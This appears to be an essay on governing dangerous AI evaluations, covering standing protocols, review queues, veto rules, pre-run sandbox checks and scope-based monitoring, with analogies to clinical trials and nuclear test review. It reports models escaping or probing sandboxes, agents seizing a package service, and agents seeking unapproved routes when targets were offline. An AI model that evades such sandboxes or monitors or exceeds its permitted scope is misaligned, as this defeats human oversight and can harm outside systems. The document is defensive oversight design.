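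An AI laboratory can also leave blanks in a protocol, but only where the risk doesn't depend on how they are filled. Copying a patient's records poses much the same risk to the patient whatever the infection is, but the risk of a cyber evaluation depends heavily on the model. A cyber evaluation protocol could therefore leave the individual task open, within an approved type, but for safety it would have to limit which models it covers.

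### What still caused delay

Researchers learned much about the weak points of a hibernated study by rehearsing one, the ASAP trial. It was to test the steroid dexamethasone in adults admitted to hospital with pandemic influenza. *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) reports that the trial had approvals in place for 40 sites. It aimed to recruit its first patient within four weeks of activation and all 2,200 within about six more weeks.

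*Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a rehearsal at one hospital. The researchers activated the trial on September 15, 2015, and three days later the drug reached the factory that had to repackage it. It did not reach the hospital until day 28, the last day of the target period, partly because the person qualified to release it was away and had no deputy. On returning, that person also questioned whether the bottles protected the drug enough from light. A junior doctor posing as a patient arrived by arrangement on day 30, and staff dispensed the drug only 23 minutes after the alert.

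The rehearsal also exposed outdated documents and wrong contact details. A more serious problem was that the usual stock-control system required pharmacists to unpack cartons whose order was part of the random assignment of treatments. Nobody had noticed this while setting up the trial. The rehearsal cost £1,995. It tested only one hospital with one willing patient, so it couldn't show how the trial would run on crowded wards.

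An AI laboratory could rehearse a standing protocol with little effort by starting a harmless test under it. The rehearsal would show whether the second checker has a deputy and whether the launch script still works with the current sandbox.

Keeping the studies ready took work every year. Hospital administrators unfamiliar with hibernation regularly tried to close the studies, and researchers had to explain again why they should stay open. One study depended on a records system that fewer and fewer doctors used, so its team had to add another system. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites a European trial platform, begun before the pandemic, that had suffered from a low sense of urgency and poor payment to participating hospitals.

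Eight of the nine British studies started when the pandemic came. In *The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio*, Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020) report what each one needed. A telephone survey went ahead without substantial changes, and a study of pregnant women only had to switch to the new infection. A study of triage in emergency departments added ambulance services and other infections, so its amended plan needed an expedited review. Another study added new sources of patient data and was still waiting for ethical and privacy permissions when they wrote. The funder had asked the teams in 2018 to adapt their studies to new infections, so they might have been able to do some of this approval work earlier.

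The ninth study never started because it relied on a national health survey that had stopped visiting homes. Staff shortages slowed the studies that did start. Docherty and colleagues report that many research staff were ill or had moved to patient care, which limited enrolment and left gaps in the data. Approval in advance had removed one cause of delay, but it could not prevent these shortages. Simpson and colleagues call the model an optimal way to prepare, though they ran the studies themselves and had no comparison group.

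### How RECOVERY started in ten days

The RECOVERY trial, which compared treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, had no standing protocol. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the investigators began drafting the plan on March 9, 2020, submitted it for approval on March 13 and enrolled the first patient on March 19. Martin Landray, one of the trial's leaders, dates the writing a day later in the BMJ's *RECOVERY trial*.

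| Study | Approval | Start of the process | First patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISARIC protocol in the UK | From April 2013 | Activation, January 17, 2020 | February 5 or 6, 2020 |
| ASAP rehearsal | July 2014 at that hospital | Activation, September 15, 2015 | October 15, 2015 (a volunteer) |
| RECOVERY | Between March 13 and 19, 2020 | Drafting, March 9, 2020 | March 19, 2020 |
| US plasma trial | April to about early May 2020 | First idea, early March 2020 | June 10, 2020 |

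RECOVERY took ten days from the start of the process, and the ISARIC study took about twenty, even though ISARIC already had a protocol. But the ISARIC team had to wait for patients to appear, and it began enrolling within a week of the UK's first confirmed case. It enrolled 101 patients during the early containment phase, which ended the day after RECOVERY's investigators began writing. Docherty and colleagues argue that nobody could develop, approve and open a study like theirs in time once a pandemic had begun. RECOVERY's speed suggests this is too strong as a general claim about approvals, although a study that opened in mid-March would have missed those early patients.

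Much of RECOVERY's speed came from how Britain handled urgent applications. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinates ethics review, opened a fast track in early March. HRA's *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020) reports that it had received more than 300 applications by late June. About 10% were for studies that England's Chief Medical Officer had called urgent, and they took less than 24 hours to review. Another 60% took less than 72 hours. Volunteers joined special committees at short notice, researchers answered questions quickly, and applications for other research fell by 30%, which freed reviewers' time. HRA's *A world-leading response to COVID-19* (2021) reports that the average review time fell from 62 days to five.

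RECOVERY also had a simple design, which *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces to a 1980s heart-attack trial that minimized the work for each hospital. Some of the preparation began before March. Simpson and colleagues describe RECOVERY's dexamethasone arm as effectively an adaptation of the hibernated ASAP trial.

The American plasma trial in the table shows that quick approval does not always lead to a quick start. According to *Creating a plasma coordination center to support COVID-19 outpatient trials*, the investigators submitted their plan within two weeks of having the idea. The federal regulator gave permission by April 2, and ethics approval followed about a month later. The first patient visit came more than a month after that, and hospitals also needed supplies of donated plasma.

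RECOVERY therefore shows that a review body can move very quickly for a few important studies if it has people to spare and others agree to wait. A laboratory could do the same for an urgent test. It couldn't do so for 12 submissions every week, because giving them all priority wouldn't get any of them reviewed sooner, and volunteers won't work at emergency pace for years. Repeated tests need an arrangement that takes less reviewing time.

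RECOVERY had something close to such an arrangement once it was running. It evaluated 14 treatments in adults over two years within the same trial, so each new treatment could use the existing hospitals and data systems. When doctors worried that hydroxychloroquine might disturb the heartbeat, the investigators added questions about heart rhythm to the follow-up form. An AI laboratory that adds a tool to an approved class of tests should likewise review what its monitor needs to look for.

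### Standard changes and the veterinarian's check

IT departments have a direct equivalent of the standing protocol. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes normal changes, which need individual authorisation, from standard changes, which are authorised in advance. A standard change, such as setting up an account for a new employee, is low-risk, well understood and fully documented. The organisation assesses the risks in full when it creates the procedure, and again only if it alters the procedure.

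IT departments often add a change to their pre-approved list after it has gone smoothly several times under ordinary approval, and remove it if it later causes an outage. A laboratory could likewise review the first few campaigns of a new type individually before writing a protocol for them. A smooth record would be less reassuring than in IT, though, because a new AI model can behave very differently from its predecessor, whereas one user account is much like the last.

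Animal research offers a more detailed guide to changes. In the United States, a committee at each institution must approve experiments on animals, and also significant changes to them. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) sorts changes by who has to agree:

- The committee must approve changes that increase pain or invasiveness, affect the safety of staff, or alter the species, the study's objectives or the lead researcher.
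- A veterinarian authorised by the committee may confirm certain changes to anaesthesia, experimental substances, methods of killing, or the number and frequency of procedures, if they fall within a policy the committee has approved.
- Office staff may handle an increase in the number of animals under an approved policy, without consulting the veterinarian.
- Office staff may correct spelling and contact details without any policy. They may also record new team members after checking their training.

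A researcher who wants to use fewer animals doesn't have to tell anyone.

The veterinarian's role is deliberately limited to checking whether the committee's policy suits these animals in these circumstances, and they must document the consultation. They can refer any request to the committee for any reason, and must refer any that falls outside the policy. The committee must review its policies at least every three years. *Veterinary Verification & Consultation (VVC)*, from the American university William & Mary, lists faster revisions and better compliance among the reasons for adopting the procedure, and provides for a back-up veterinarian.

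The same change can appear on two lists. A veterinarian may confirm an increase in the frequency of injections, but the committee must approve it if it causes more pain. The effect of a change therefore matters more than its name. In a cyber evaluation, doubling the length of a run may count as a change in quantity, but it also gives the model twice as long to find a flaw in the sandbox.

### A one-page protocol for offline cyber evaluations

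This example applies these ideas to capture-the-flag challenges in a sealed sandbox with reduced safeguards. Most of the limits follow Anthropic's current rules for its testers, and the numbers are illustrative.

**Standing protocol: offline capture-the-flag tests**

The head of evaluation infrastructure owns this protocol, with a named deputy. Evaluators on the attached list who have completed the sandbox training may use it. It expires 90 days after approval. The main danger is that a model leaves the sandbox and attacks outside systems. Approval assumes that the listed models have tried to break out of this sandbox and failed.

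| Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version is on the approved list | The launch script compares its fingerprint with the list |
| The sandbox can connect only to the model's own service, and internal package servers count as connections | A script reads the network rules, then tries a list of other destinations and cancels the launch if any answers |
| The sandbox contains no passwords or access keys | A scanner searches its files and settings |
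| The sandbox software and tools match the approved versions | The launch script compares their fingerprints |
| Every task has a solution that works in this sandbox | A script replays the recorded solution |
| The prompt names the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries | A script compares it with the approved text, and a second person confirms that no target shares its name with a real system |
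| Each sandbox holds one agent, and runs share no files or messages | The scheduler enforces the separation |
| A run lasts no more than eight hours, and a campaign has no more than 500 runs | The scheduler stops anything longer or larger |
| The monitor can block a forbidden action, end the run and alert a person | A script attempts a harmless forbidden action before each campaign |
| Somebody with stop authority is on call | A second person checks that they answered a test alert that day |

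If a check fails before a run, the run doesn't start. If one fails during a run, the run stops and the owner suspends the protocol until somebody explains the failure.

Anthropic asks testers to write boundaries in the prompt as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude was wrongly told it had no access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

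These limits would have excluded the runs behind the main incidents of 2026 from the protocol. OpenAI's package service and AISI's deliberate internet access would both have broken the limit on connections, and a connection test would probably have found the open access in the Anthropic incidents. This is a weak test of the limits because anyone who writes them after an incident will include the conditions that led to it, and the next failure may involve something the table doesn't mention.

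Automatic checks also confirm only that a test matches the approved description. The reviewers may have been wrong to judge that description safe, so the protocol requires a live monitor as well as a sealed network.

### Which changes end the protocol's cover

The sample protocol no longer covers a test once it involves a new model generation, a new tool or any network access. The test then goes to individual review.

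The protocol needs to define "new generation", because a developer can give a much stronger model a version number that suggests a small update. It could count a model as a new generation if the developer trained it from a new base, or if it beats the strongest approved model by more than a set margin on a fixed group of sealed tests. Reviewers would examine the new model's first test campaign and its break-out attempts individually. If the sandbox held, they could add the model to the approved list.

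An existing tool with new capabilities counts as a new tool. For example, a file viewer becomes more hazardous if it gains the ability to run the files it opens, even though its name stays the same. Network access includes temporary connections, such as one opened for ten minutes to download software, and connections that reach only another internal machine. An evaluator may consider both routine, so the script should treat either as a failure regardless of the reason.

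Other changes can follow the animal-research model:

| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Fewer runs, or a corrected spelling outside the scope instructions | Nobody, but the evaluator records it |
| A new evaluator | The owner, after checking their training |
| A new task of an approved type | A second person, who confirms that it meets every limit |
| A later version of an approved model, below the set margin | The owner, after a new break-out attempt |
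| Longer runs, several agents in one sandbox, or a weaker monitor | The reviewers |

Like the veterinarian, the second person and the owner should be able to confirm that a change fits the protocol or send it to the reviewers, but they should not be able to approve an exception.

The protocol's owner should also suspend it if somebody publishes a serious flaw in the sandbox software, or if another laboratory reports an escape from a similar set-up. Evaluators should then stop any runs in progress. An ordinary expiry date is less urgent, so a campaign that has already started could finish.

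### Twelve submissions a week, recalculated

In the earlier example, reviewers could handle 10 submissions a week and 12 arrived, so the backlog grew by two a week. Suppose standing protocols now cover 80% of submissions, and those tests start without waiting. The other 2.4 a week are harder, and take ten hours each instead of the previous average of four. With 40 hours a week between them, the two reviewers can finish four. Utilisation is 60%, and under the same assumptions as before the mean wait is about 0.4 weeks:

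$$W_q = \frac{0.6}{1-0.6} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.375 \text{ weeks}$$

The result depends heavily on the share that the protocols cover:

| Share covered | Left for review each week | Utilisation | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 150% | keeps growing |
| 70% | 3.6 | 90% | 2.25 weeks |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 0.75 weeks |
| 80% | 2.4 | 60% | 0.4 weeks |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30% | 0.1 weeks |

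If the protocols cover only half of the submissions, six a week still need review and the backlog grows by two a week, just as it did without protocols. Coverage has to exceed two thirds before the reviewers can keep up.

The 50% row is probably too pessimistic, because it is based on ten hours for every remaining submission. If the hard 20% take ten hours each, the routine ones must average two and a half hours to keep the overall average at the original four. With half of the submissions covered, the remaining six would include 2.4 hard ones and 3.6 routine ones, and would need 33 hours of review a week. The reviewers could manage that, with a mean wait of about 0.9 weeks. A laboratory should therefore time its reviews of routine and hard tests separately before deciding how much coverage it needs.

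Protocols also take up reviewing time. If the laboratory has four protocols and renewing each takes 20 hours twice a year, renewals take about three hours of the reviewers' time a week. When protocols cover 80% of runs, this raises the mean wait from about 0.4 weeks to 0.5. Later checks on covered runs would take more of the reviewers' time unless other staff did them.

### Whether better models make every approval stale

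One objection to standing protocols is that models improve too quickly for any standing approval to stay valid. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain the next, and a protocol's official approval can give evaluators false confidence. AISI's reliance on an old judgement supports this objection.

Individual review has the same problem, because reviewers also rely on evidence from older models and may approve a familiar set-up out of habit. A well-written protocol can be safer, since a script can block any run that uses an unlisted model, even when staff are busy. This check works only if the list is accurate and nobody can add a model to it under deadline pressure.

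Capability can also rise without a new model if evaluators find better prompts, give the model more time, or let several copies work together. The sample protocol therefore fixes the tools, the length of a run and the number of agents. A limit on better prompting methods is harder to write, so the main protection against them is a short expiry period. The margin between model generations has a similar weakness, because the tests may underestimate what a model can do.

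A standing protocol can save reviewing time even if it is renewed often. If renewing a protocol takes 20 hours and each routine review takes two and a half, avoiding eight reviews saves as much time as the renewal takes. In the example, each of the four protocols covers about 2.4 submissions a week, so it reaches that point in a little over three weeks. A protocol that lasted only 90 days would still save far more reviewing time than its renewal took. If a new model voided every protocol once a month, each would save a net of only about six hours a month, and the laboratory might do better to review campaigns individually.

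The timing of renewals is a bigger problem than the total work they require. A new model generation voids all four protocols at once, and renewing them would take the two reviewers two full weeks, during which another 24 submissions would arrive. This would happen just before a release, when evaluators most need to test. The laboratory can reduce the delay by running break-out attempts on an early checkpoint while training continues, then repeating a shorter set on the final model. It can also renew the most used protocol first.

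Renewal can still fall behind. Anthropic's checks on training environments were overloaded by the spring of 2026, even though the company had updated them with each model generation. An owner who has to requalify a sandbox for every new model could be overloaded too. If the evidence isn't ready when the protocol expires, the protocol should lapse, even though that sends its tests back into the queue.

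## Reviewing the tests that no standing protocol covers

Standing protocols leave the most hazardous and least familiar tests for individual review. In the last worked example, 2.4 such submissions a week remained, and each waited about two working days before anyone started on it. These submissions still need careful reading, but a laboratory can save time through its choice of who reads a submission, who can refuse it, what happens when a decision is late and which submission goes first. The US nuclear weapons programme had to make similar choices when it reviewed its underground tests.

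### The panel that reviewed underground nuclear tests

On December 18, 1970, an underground nuclear test in Nevada, code-named Baneberry, vented radioactive material that monitors tracked as far as the Canadian border. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, puts the release at 6.7 million curies (a unit of radioactivity), about a quarter of the total from all major underground releases up to then. After Baneberry, a Containment Evaluation Panel reviewed every proposed test.

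Six of the panel's members represented institutions, including the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos, Sandia National Laboratory, the Defense Nuclear Agency and the US Geological Survey, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The panel's charter, which appears in the study's chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, made it an independent organisation reporting to the manager of Nevada Operations, the government's office for the test site. Members had to judge containment without regard to cost. But not all of them were outsiders, since the chairman in 1988 came from Livermore, one of the two laboratories whose tests made up most of the panel's work.

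The laboratory running a test chose a drill hole and planned how to fill it so that nothing could leak to the surface. Geologists examined the surrounding rock. The laboratory then presented the full plan to the panel two to three months before the explosion, according to the chapter *The Nuclear Testing Program*. Each member recorded a judgement of "high confidence", "adequate degree of confidence" or "some doubt", or stated that they could not categorise the plan.

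The panel could not forbid a test. Its chairman made a recommendation to the manager, who decided whether to request authority to detonate. The request went to the Department of Energy's Office of Military Application for approval and included every panel member's statement. If the manager wanted to overrule a member who had doubts, he would have had to send those doubts to the people whose approval he needed, so he was unlikely to try.

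After approval, a test controller took over, advised by a radiation scientist, a meteorologist, a doctor and a scientist who usually came from the sponsoring laboratory. The day before the test, they held a formal briefing on whether crews had followed the plan the panel reviewed. On the morning of the test, they updated the forecast of where fallout would go if the test leaked. The controller alone then decided whether to proceed. If the test was delayed, they repeated the relevant meetings.

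More than 12 tests a year went through this process. By Little's law, only two or three would have been between the panel and detonation at any time. An AI laboratory that receives nine submissions a week gets 12 in less than ten days, so it could review only a small share of its tests this way.

The schedule left time for the review. Miners could need 12 months to prepare a tunnel test. Drilling a hole took six to eight weeks, but Livermore and Los Alamos drilled continuously and kept finished holes in stock. The laboratories could presumably prepare the device and instruments while the panel considered the plan, so the review may have added little delay. However, we can't tell from the timetable how often a test slipped because a panel member objected.

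From 1971 to 1988, containment failures and later seepage released about 11,500 curies in total, less than 0.2% of the release from Baneberry. The panel was not solely responsible for this reduction, because engineers were also learning from past leaks which rocks and faults to avoid.

No guideline defined "adequate" confidence, so the grade could have meant a one in 100 chance of a leak or one in a million. An AI laboratory could easily repeat this mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that people who valued nuclear testing would accept more risk than people who opposed it. Asking reviewers for a probability as well as a grade would show whether two who both wrote "adequate" meant the same thing, though it wouldn't settle how much risk to accept.

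### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines set out a similar review, but for reinforcement-learning training runs on its most advanced models rather than for evaluations. The team responsible for a run must describe how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave. Someone else then looks for flaws in the team's argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report. The team must respond to that report.

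The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto it. According to 卜, the leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors must have enough access to check its claims. A plan must be ready for pausing every affected run at once if a discovery, such as a software flaw, could undermine the case.

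In one guideline, OpenAI recommends using partly trained models to attack its own sandboxes and find gaps, "subject to a safety analysis", as The Indian Express quotes it. This is the closest the guidelines come to prior approval of an evaluation, but it applies only to attacks on the laboratory's own defences.

A laboratory could still borrow the other provisions for its most hazardous tests. When agents took control of OpenAI's package service in early July, the rule on new facts would have voided every approval that relied on that service. To apply such a rule quickly, the laboratory would need a searchable list of what each approval assumes, so that staff could find every test that used the service.

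In its reviews between stages, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Many evaluations take place during the research stage and provide evidence for the review held before employees start using the model. A stage review can therefore stop a model from advancing, but it usually happens too late to stop a dangerous test of that model.

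OpenAI has separately proposed that companies show their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how to enforce this requirement.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He says reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and companies would carry on with "a stamp of approval". Westover is writing about the decision to deploy a model. A safety case for a single sealed test is easier to check, because it mainly has to show that the model can't reach anything outside for a few hours, and staff can try the connections themselves. His objection is stronger for a test with live internet access,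 where safety depends on how the model behaves or how quickly somebody notices misconduct.

### How many reviewers, and who can refuse

A second reader may notice what the first one missed, but the extra reading takes reviewers' time. If both reviewers in the example spent ten hours on every submission, they could finish only two a week while 2.4 arrived, and the backlog would grow. Even a three-hour second reading would raise the mean wait from about 0.4 weeks to 1.15. OpenAI's dissenting report suggests an alternative in which a colleague outside the review team writes the dissent while the main reviewer is reading. This takes no time from the reviewers and may not lengthen the process.

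The voting rule also affects both delay and scrutiny. Suppose each of three reviewers would reject 60% of faulty tests and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Faulty tests stopped | Sound tests sent back |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 3% |
| Any of three can veto | 94% | 27% |

A majority vote mostly protects evaluators from one unreasonable reviewer and stops few additional faulty tests. A veto stops many more, but it also sends back over a quarter of the sound tests. A veto is often reasonable for a test that could harm outsiders, but usually not for one that could at worst waste computing time.

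The figures make the veto look more effective than it is because real reviewers share some of their mistakes. If all three wrongly believe that a sandbox is sealed, they will all approve the test whatever the voting rule. Reviewers with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's guidelines. He would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power to refuse.

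People often cite the space shuttle Challenger to argue for vetoes. In 1986 engineers warned against launching it in cold weather, but managers went ahead and seven astronauts died. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the company's earlier rules, argues that the disaster would not have happened if the engineers had held a veto. The essay proposes that four groups must sign off on a risky decision, though individual members could disagree without blocking it. The nuclear panel offers a milder alternative, in which reviewers can't refuse a test but whoever approves it must first read their objections. This causes less delay than a veto, but it works only if the person who decides could face consequences for ignoring a written warning.

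Vetoes can also cause delay because the people who hold them are busy. If three leaders each take one working day on average to answer, with some variation, asking them one after another takes three days on average. Asking all three at once takes about 1.8 days, the average time until the slowest replies. Each leader should have a deputy with the same power to refuse. A leader who uses the veto should have to name the claim that failed and the evidence that would change the decision, so that the evaluators know what to fix.

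### What happens when a decision is late

In the US, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a clinical hold. It also needs approval from an ethics board. The FDA can order a hold because the risk is unreasonable or because the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The company therefore knows the longest it will wait for a first answer, and the FDA has to act if it wants to stop the trial.

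By contrast, if the FAA misses its 180-day limit for reviewing a commercial rocket launch, the company still can't launch. The missed deadline delays the company but doesn't expose anyone to an unreviewed launch.

In an AI laboratory, automatic permission would be least safe when reviewers were busiest. With 2.4 submissions a week in the worked example, about 20% would still be undecided after one week and 4% after two. But if ten submissions arrived together before a release, reviewers could finish only about eight in two weeks. The other two tests could then start without a decision, and they would be the hardest two if reviewers had done the easy ones first.

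Reviewers who lack the information to decide could order a hold, as the FDA can. But a tired reviewer might order holds just to gain time, and then the deadline would no longer limit the delay. Drug trials also differ from evaluations because the people most at risk in a trial have agreed to take part, while the owners of an outside computer system that a model might attack have not.

If reviewers miss the deadline for a test that could reach outsiders, the test should still not run without approval. The submission could instead move to the front of the queue, and a named senior person would have to approve it, refuse it or request specific information within a day. Automatic permission is more reasonable where a wrong decision would do little harm, for example when an evaluator makes a minor change to a campaign that has no network access.

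### Which submission goes first

Reviewing submissions in order of arrival is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it can make an urgent test wait behind one that nobody needs until next month. After its July pause, OpenAI put safety and alignment work first. That rule would do little to rank evaluations, because most evaluations of dangerous capabilities could be described as safety work.

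Priority doesn't create capacity. If reviews take equally long on average and reviewers finish whatever they have started, the mean wait over all submissions stays at about 0.4 weeks. Only its distribution changes:

| Share marked urgent | Mean wait if urgent | Mean wait otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.18 weeks | 0.44 weeks |
| 50% | 0.21 weeks | 0.54 weeks |
| 90% | 0.33 weeks | 0.82 weeks |

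When a quarter of submissions are urgent, they wait less than half as long as before, and the others wait only a little longer. When 90% are urgent, the label barely shortens their wait, and the remaining 10% wait more than twice as long. Someone other than the evaluator should therefore decide what counts as urgent.

A better criterion is how much would be lost by waiting. A test is urgent if employees are already using the model, if an outside evaluator's access ends on Friday, or if the result will decide which safeguards go into a release. Under a rule from queueing theory, reviewers should divide the weekly cost of delay by the hours the review will take, and start with the highest result. Suppose one submission loses $20,000 for each week of delay and needs 20 hours of review, and another loses $10,000 and needs four hours. If the reviewers work a combined 40 hours a week, starting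 with the 20-hour review delays the other by half a week, which costs $5,000, while starting with the four-hour review delays the other by a tenth of a week, which costs $2,000.

This rule can leave a submission waiting indefinitely if it takes long to review and its delay does little harm, so reviewers also need a maximum wait, after which the oldest submission goes next. Priority should change only the order of the reviews. If an urgent label also shortens the review, evaluators with the most dangerous tests will have the strongest reason to ask for it.

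### Early consultation and reviewers inside the laboratory

Evaluators can ask reviewers about a plan before they file it, much as drug companies can meet with the FDA before applying. Suppose a two-hour conversation lowers the share of submissions that reviewers return from a quarter to one in ten. If each review takes ten hours, the reviewers' weekly work falls only from 32 hours to 31.5, because the conversations take up most of the time saved on second reviews. If second reviews take only half as long, the conversations take slightly more of the reviewers' time than they save. The evaluators benefit most, because they redo their work only a third as often.

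Consultation can also hide delay, as it does in the FAA's figures, unless the laboratory measures it from the first conversation. One person should advise and another decide, because a reviewer who helped design a sandbox may be slow to see its faults.

Reviewers can also work inside the laboratory. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" that includes office space, hardware and internal systems. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic's employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as model design.

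OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The assessors can see partly trained models, source code and monitoring systems where their work requires it, and can talk to the researchers responsible. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

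These assessors will investigate and publish findings, not approve tests, but the same access could speed up an approval. A reviewer who can open the network settings doesn't need to send a question and wait a day for the answer. An embedded reviewer can also notice problems that no submission mentions. Someone who had followed both the agents' messages at OpenAI in May and the restart in July might have connected them.

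The drawback is that what Apollo can publish depends partly on OpenAI, its host. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns only from employees' conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR said that in an earlier pilot with METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

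Employees also have to feel free to talk to embedded reviewers. Mint reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing secrets to an outside safety researcher. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. Whoever is right, a laboratory with embedded reviewers should put in writing what staff may discuss with them, or cautious employees will probably say too little.

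### One submission from filing to decision

Suppose an evaluator wants 20 copies of an unreleased model to attack a simulated company network together, with the filters off. The campaign has 40 tasks and 300 runs, and the agents install software from an internal package server. The sample standing protocol excludes package servers and groups of agents, so the campaign needs individual review.

The evaluator submits the test for review on Monday morning, with the network settings included. A coordinator assigns a main reviewer and asks an engineer from another team to write a dissent. The submission waits two days while the reviewer finishes other work.

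The main reviewer starts on Wednesday and spends ten hours on it over two and a half days. On Thursday she asks what the package server can reach, and the evaluator answers that afternoon while she reads the rest. Meanwhile, the engineer spends four hours on the dissent and finds that three of the 40 tasks have no recorded solution. By Friday midday the reviewer and the engineer have agreed on two changes. The evaluators must replace the package server, which can forward requests to the internet, with a fixed set of packages inside the sandbox, and they must remove the three tasks.

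The repairs and a supervised attempt by the model to break out take two working days. On Tuesday afternoon the same reviewer spends two hours checking only the changes and the break-out result. She then sends the case and the dissent to three senior leaders at the same time. Each needs half an hour to read them, but the last one does not answer until Thursday evening.

| Step | Working days | Who has to act |
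|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 2 | Reviewers |
| Main review and dissent | 2.5 | Main reviewer, dissenting engineer |
| Repairs and break-out attempt | 2 | Evaluators |
| Check of the changes | 0.5 | Main reviewer |
| Senior decisions | 2 | Three leaders |
| **Total** | **9** | |

The reviewer, engineer and leaders spend 17.5 hours on the case, spread over nine working days. The easiest delay to cut is at the end, where 90 minutes of reading takes two days. If the coordinator had booked the three leaders for Wednesday morning as soon as the evaluators gave a date for the repairs, the decision could have come a day and a half earlier. Cutting the main review from ten hours to five would have saved at most a day and a quarter, and the reviewer might have missed the package server's connection.

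If the evaluators had filed ten working days before the sandbox was ready, nearly all of this would have happened while they were building it. They could also have changed the plan for the package server instead of replacing the server itself. Only the break-out result would have had to wait until the sandbox was finished.

The written decision should name the model version, the sandbox version, the limit of 20 agents per run and the number of runs remaining, which is 297 if the three tasks had one run each. Like a standing protocol, it should give an expiry date and list the assumptions behind the approval. The dissent stays on file with the decision. If the evaluators later ask for more campaigns with groups of agents, the reviewers can use both documents to decide whether a standing protocol could cover them.

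## Checks before, during and after each run

Under a standing protocol, evaluators can start a test without anyone reviewing it, so the laboratory needs another way to know that each run stays within the approved limits. It can check the set-up before the run, monitor the model during it, and audit a sample of the records afterwards. Earlier checks can prevent more harm, because a failed set-up check stops the run from starting, while an audit a week later can only prevent harm from future runs.

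### Confirming the set-up before the run

Anthropic introduced its pre-run checks of the sandbox, the task and the prompt after concluding that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It searched transcripts from its recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to outside systems being compromised.

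A script can look for open connections in seconds, so it can run before every test. It finds only the routes its authors thought to try, but the supervised break-out attempt can find others. Anthropic wants the model to examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses first, and to stop and report if it escapes. Testers should keep the internet disconnected during the attempt and ideally put the whole sandbox inside a second one. This supervision is practical once per campaign but not before each of 500 runs.

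A task can become unsolvable during a campaign. If the target machine crashes after someone has tested the recorded solution, agents in the remaining runs have no legitimate way to succeed. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when its target is offline. The launch script should therefore confirm that the target responds before every run.

| What to confirm | Automatically, before every run | Once per campaign, and after any relevant change |
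|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is sealed | A script tries a list of outside destinations | The model tries to break out while a person watches |
| The task is solvable | A script checks that the target machine responds | A script replays the recorded solution to every task |
| The prompt states the scope | A script compares the prompt with the approved text | A second person checks the text against the intended targets |
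| The monitor works | A script checks that the monitor receives data from the sandbox | Staff trigger a harmless forbidden action and confirm that the run stops |

The launch script should enforce these checks, because a warning that the evaluator can dismiss gives much less protection, especially close to a deadline.

### Monitoring against the permitted scope

In a cyber evaluation the model is supposed to attack something, so a monitor that looked for attacks in general would raise an alarm on every run. The monitor needs a description of the targets, actions and connections the test permits. Anthropic asks testers to provide this and to have the monitor follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor can be a set of rules, another AI model, or both. Rules are quick and consistent, but they can't judge what the tested model is trying to do. An AI model can, but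 it costs more to run and makes its own mistakes.

The monitor also needs to consider the run as a whole, because a series of actions can break the limits even when each one looks harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused employees' access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access for limited use.

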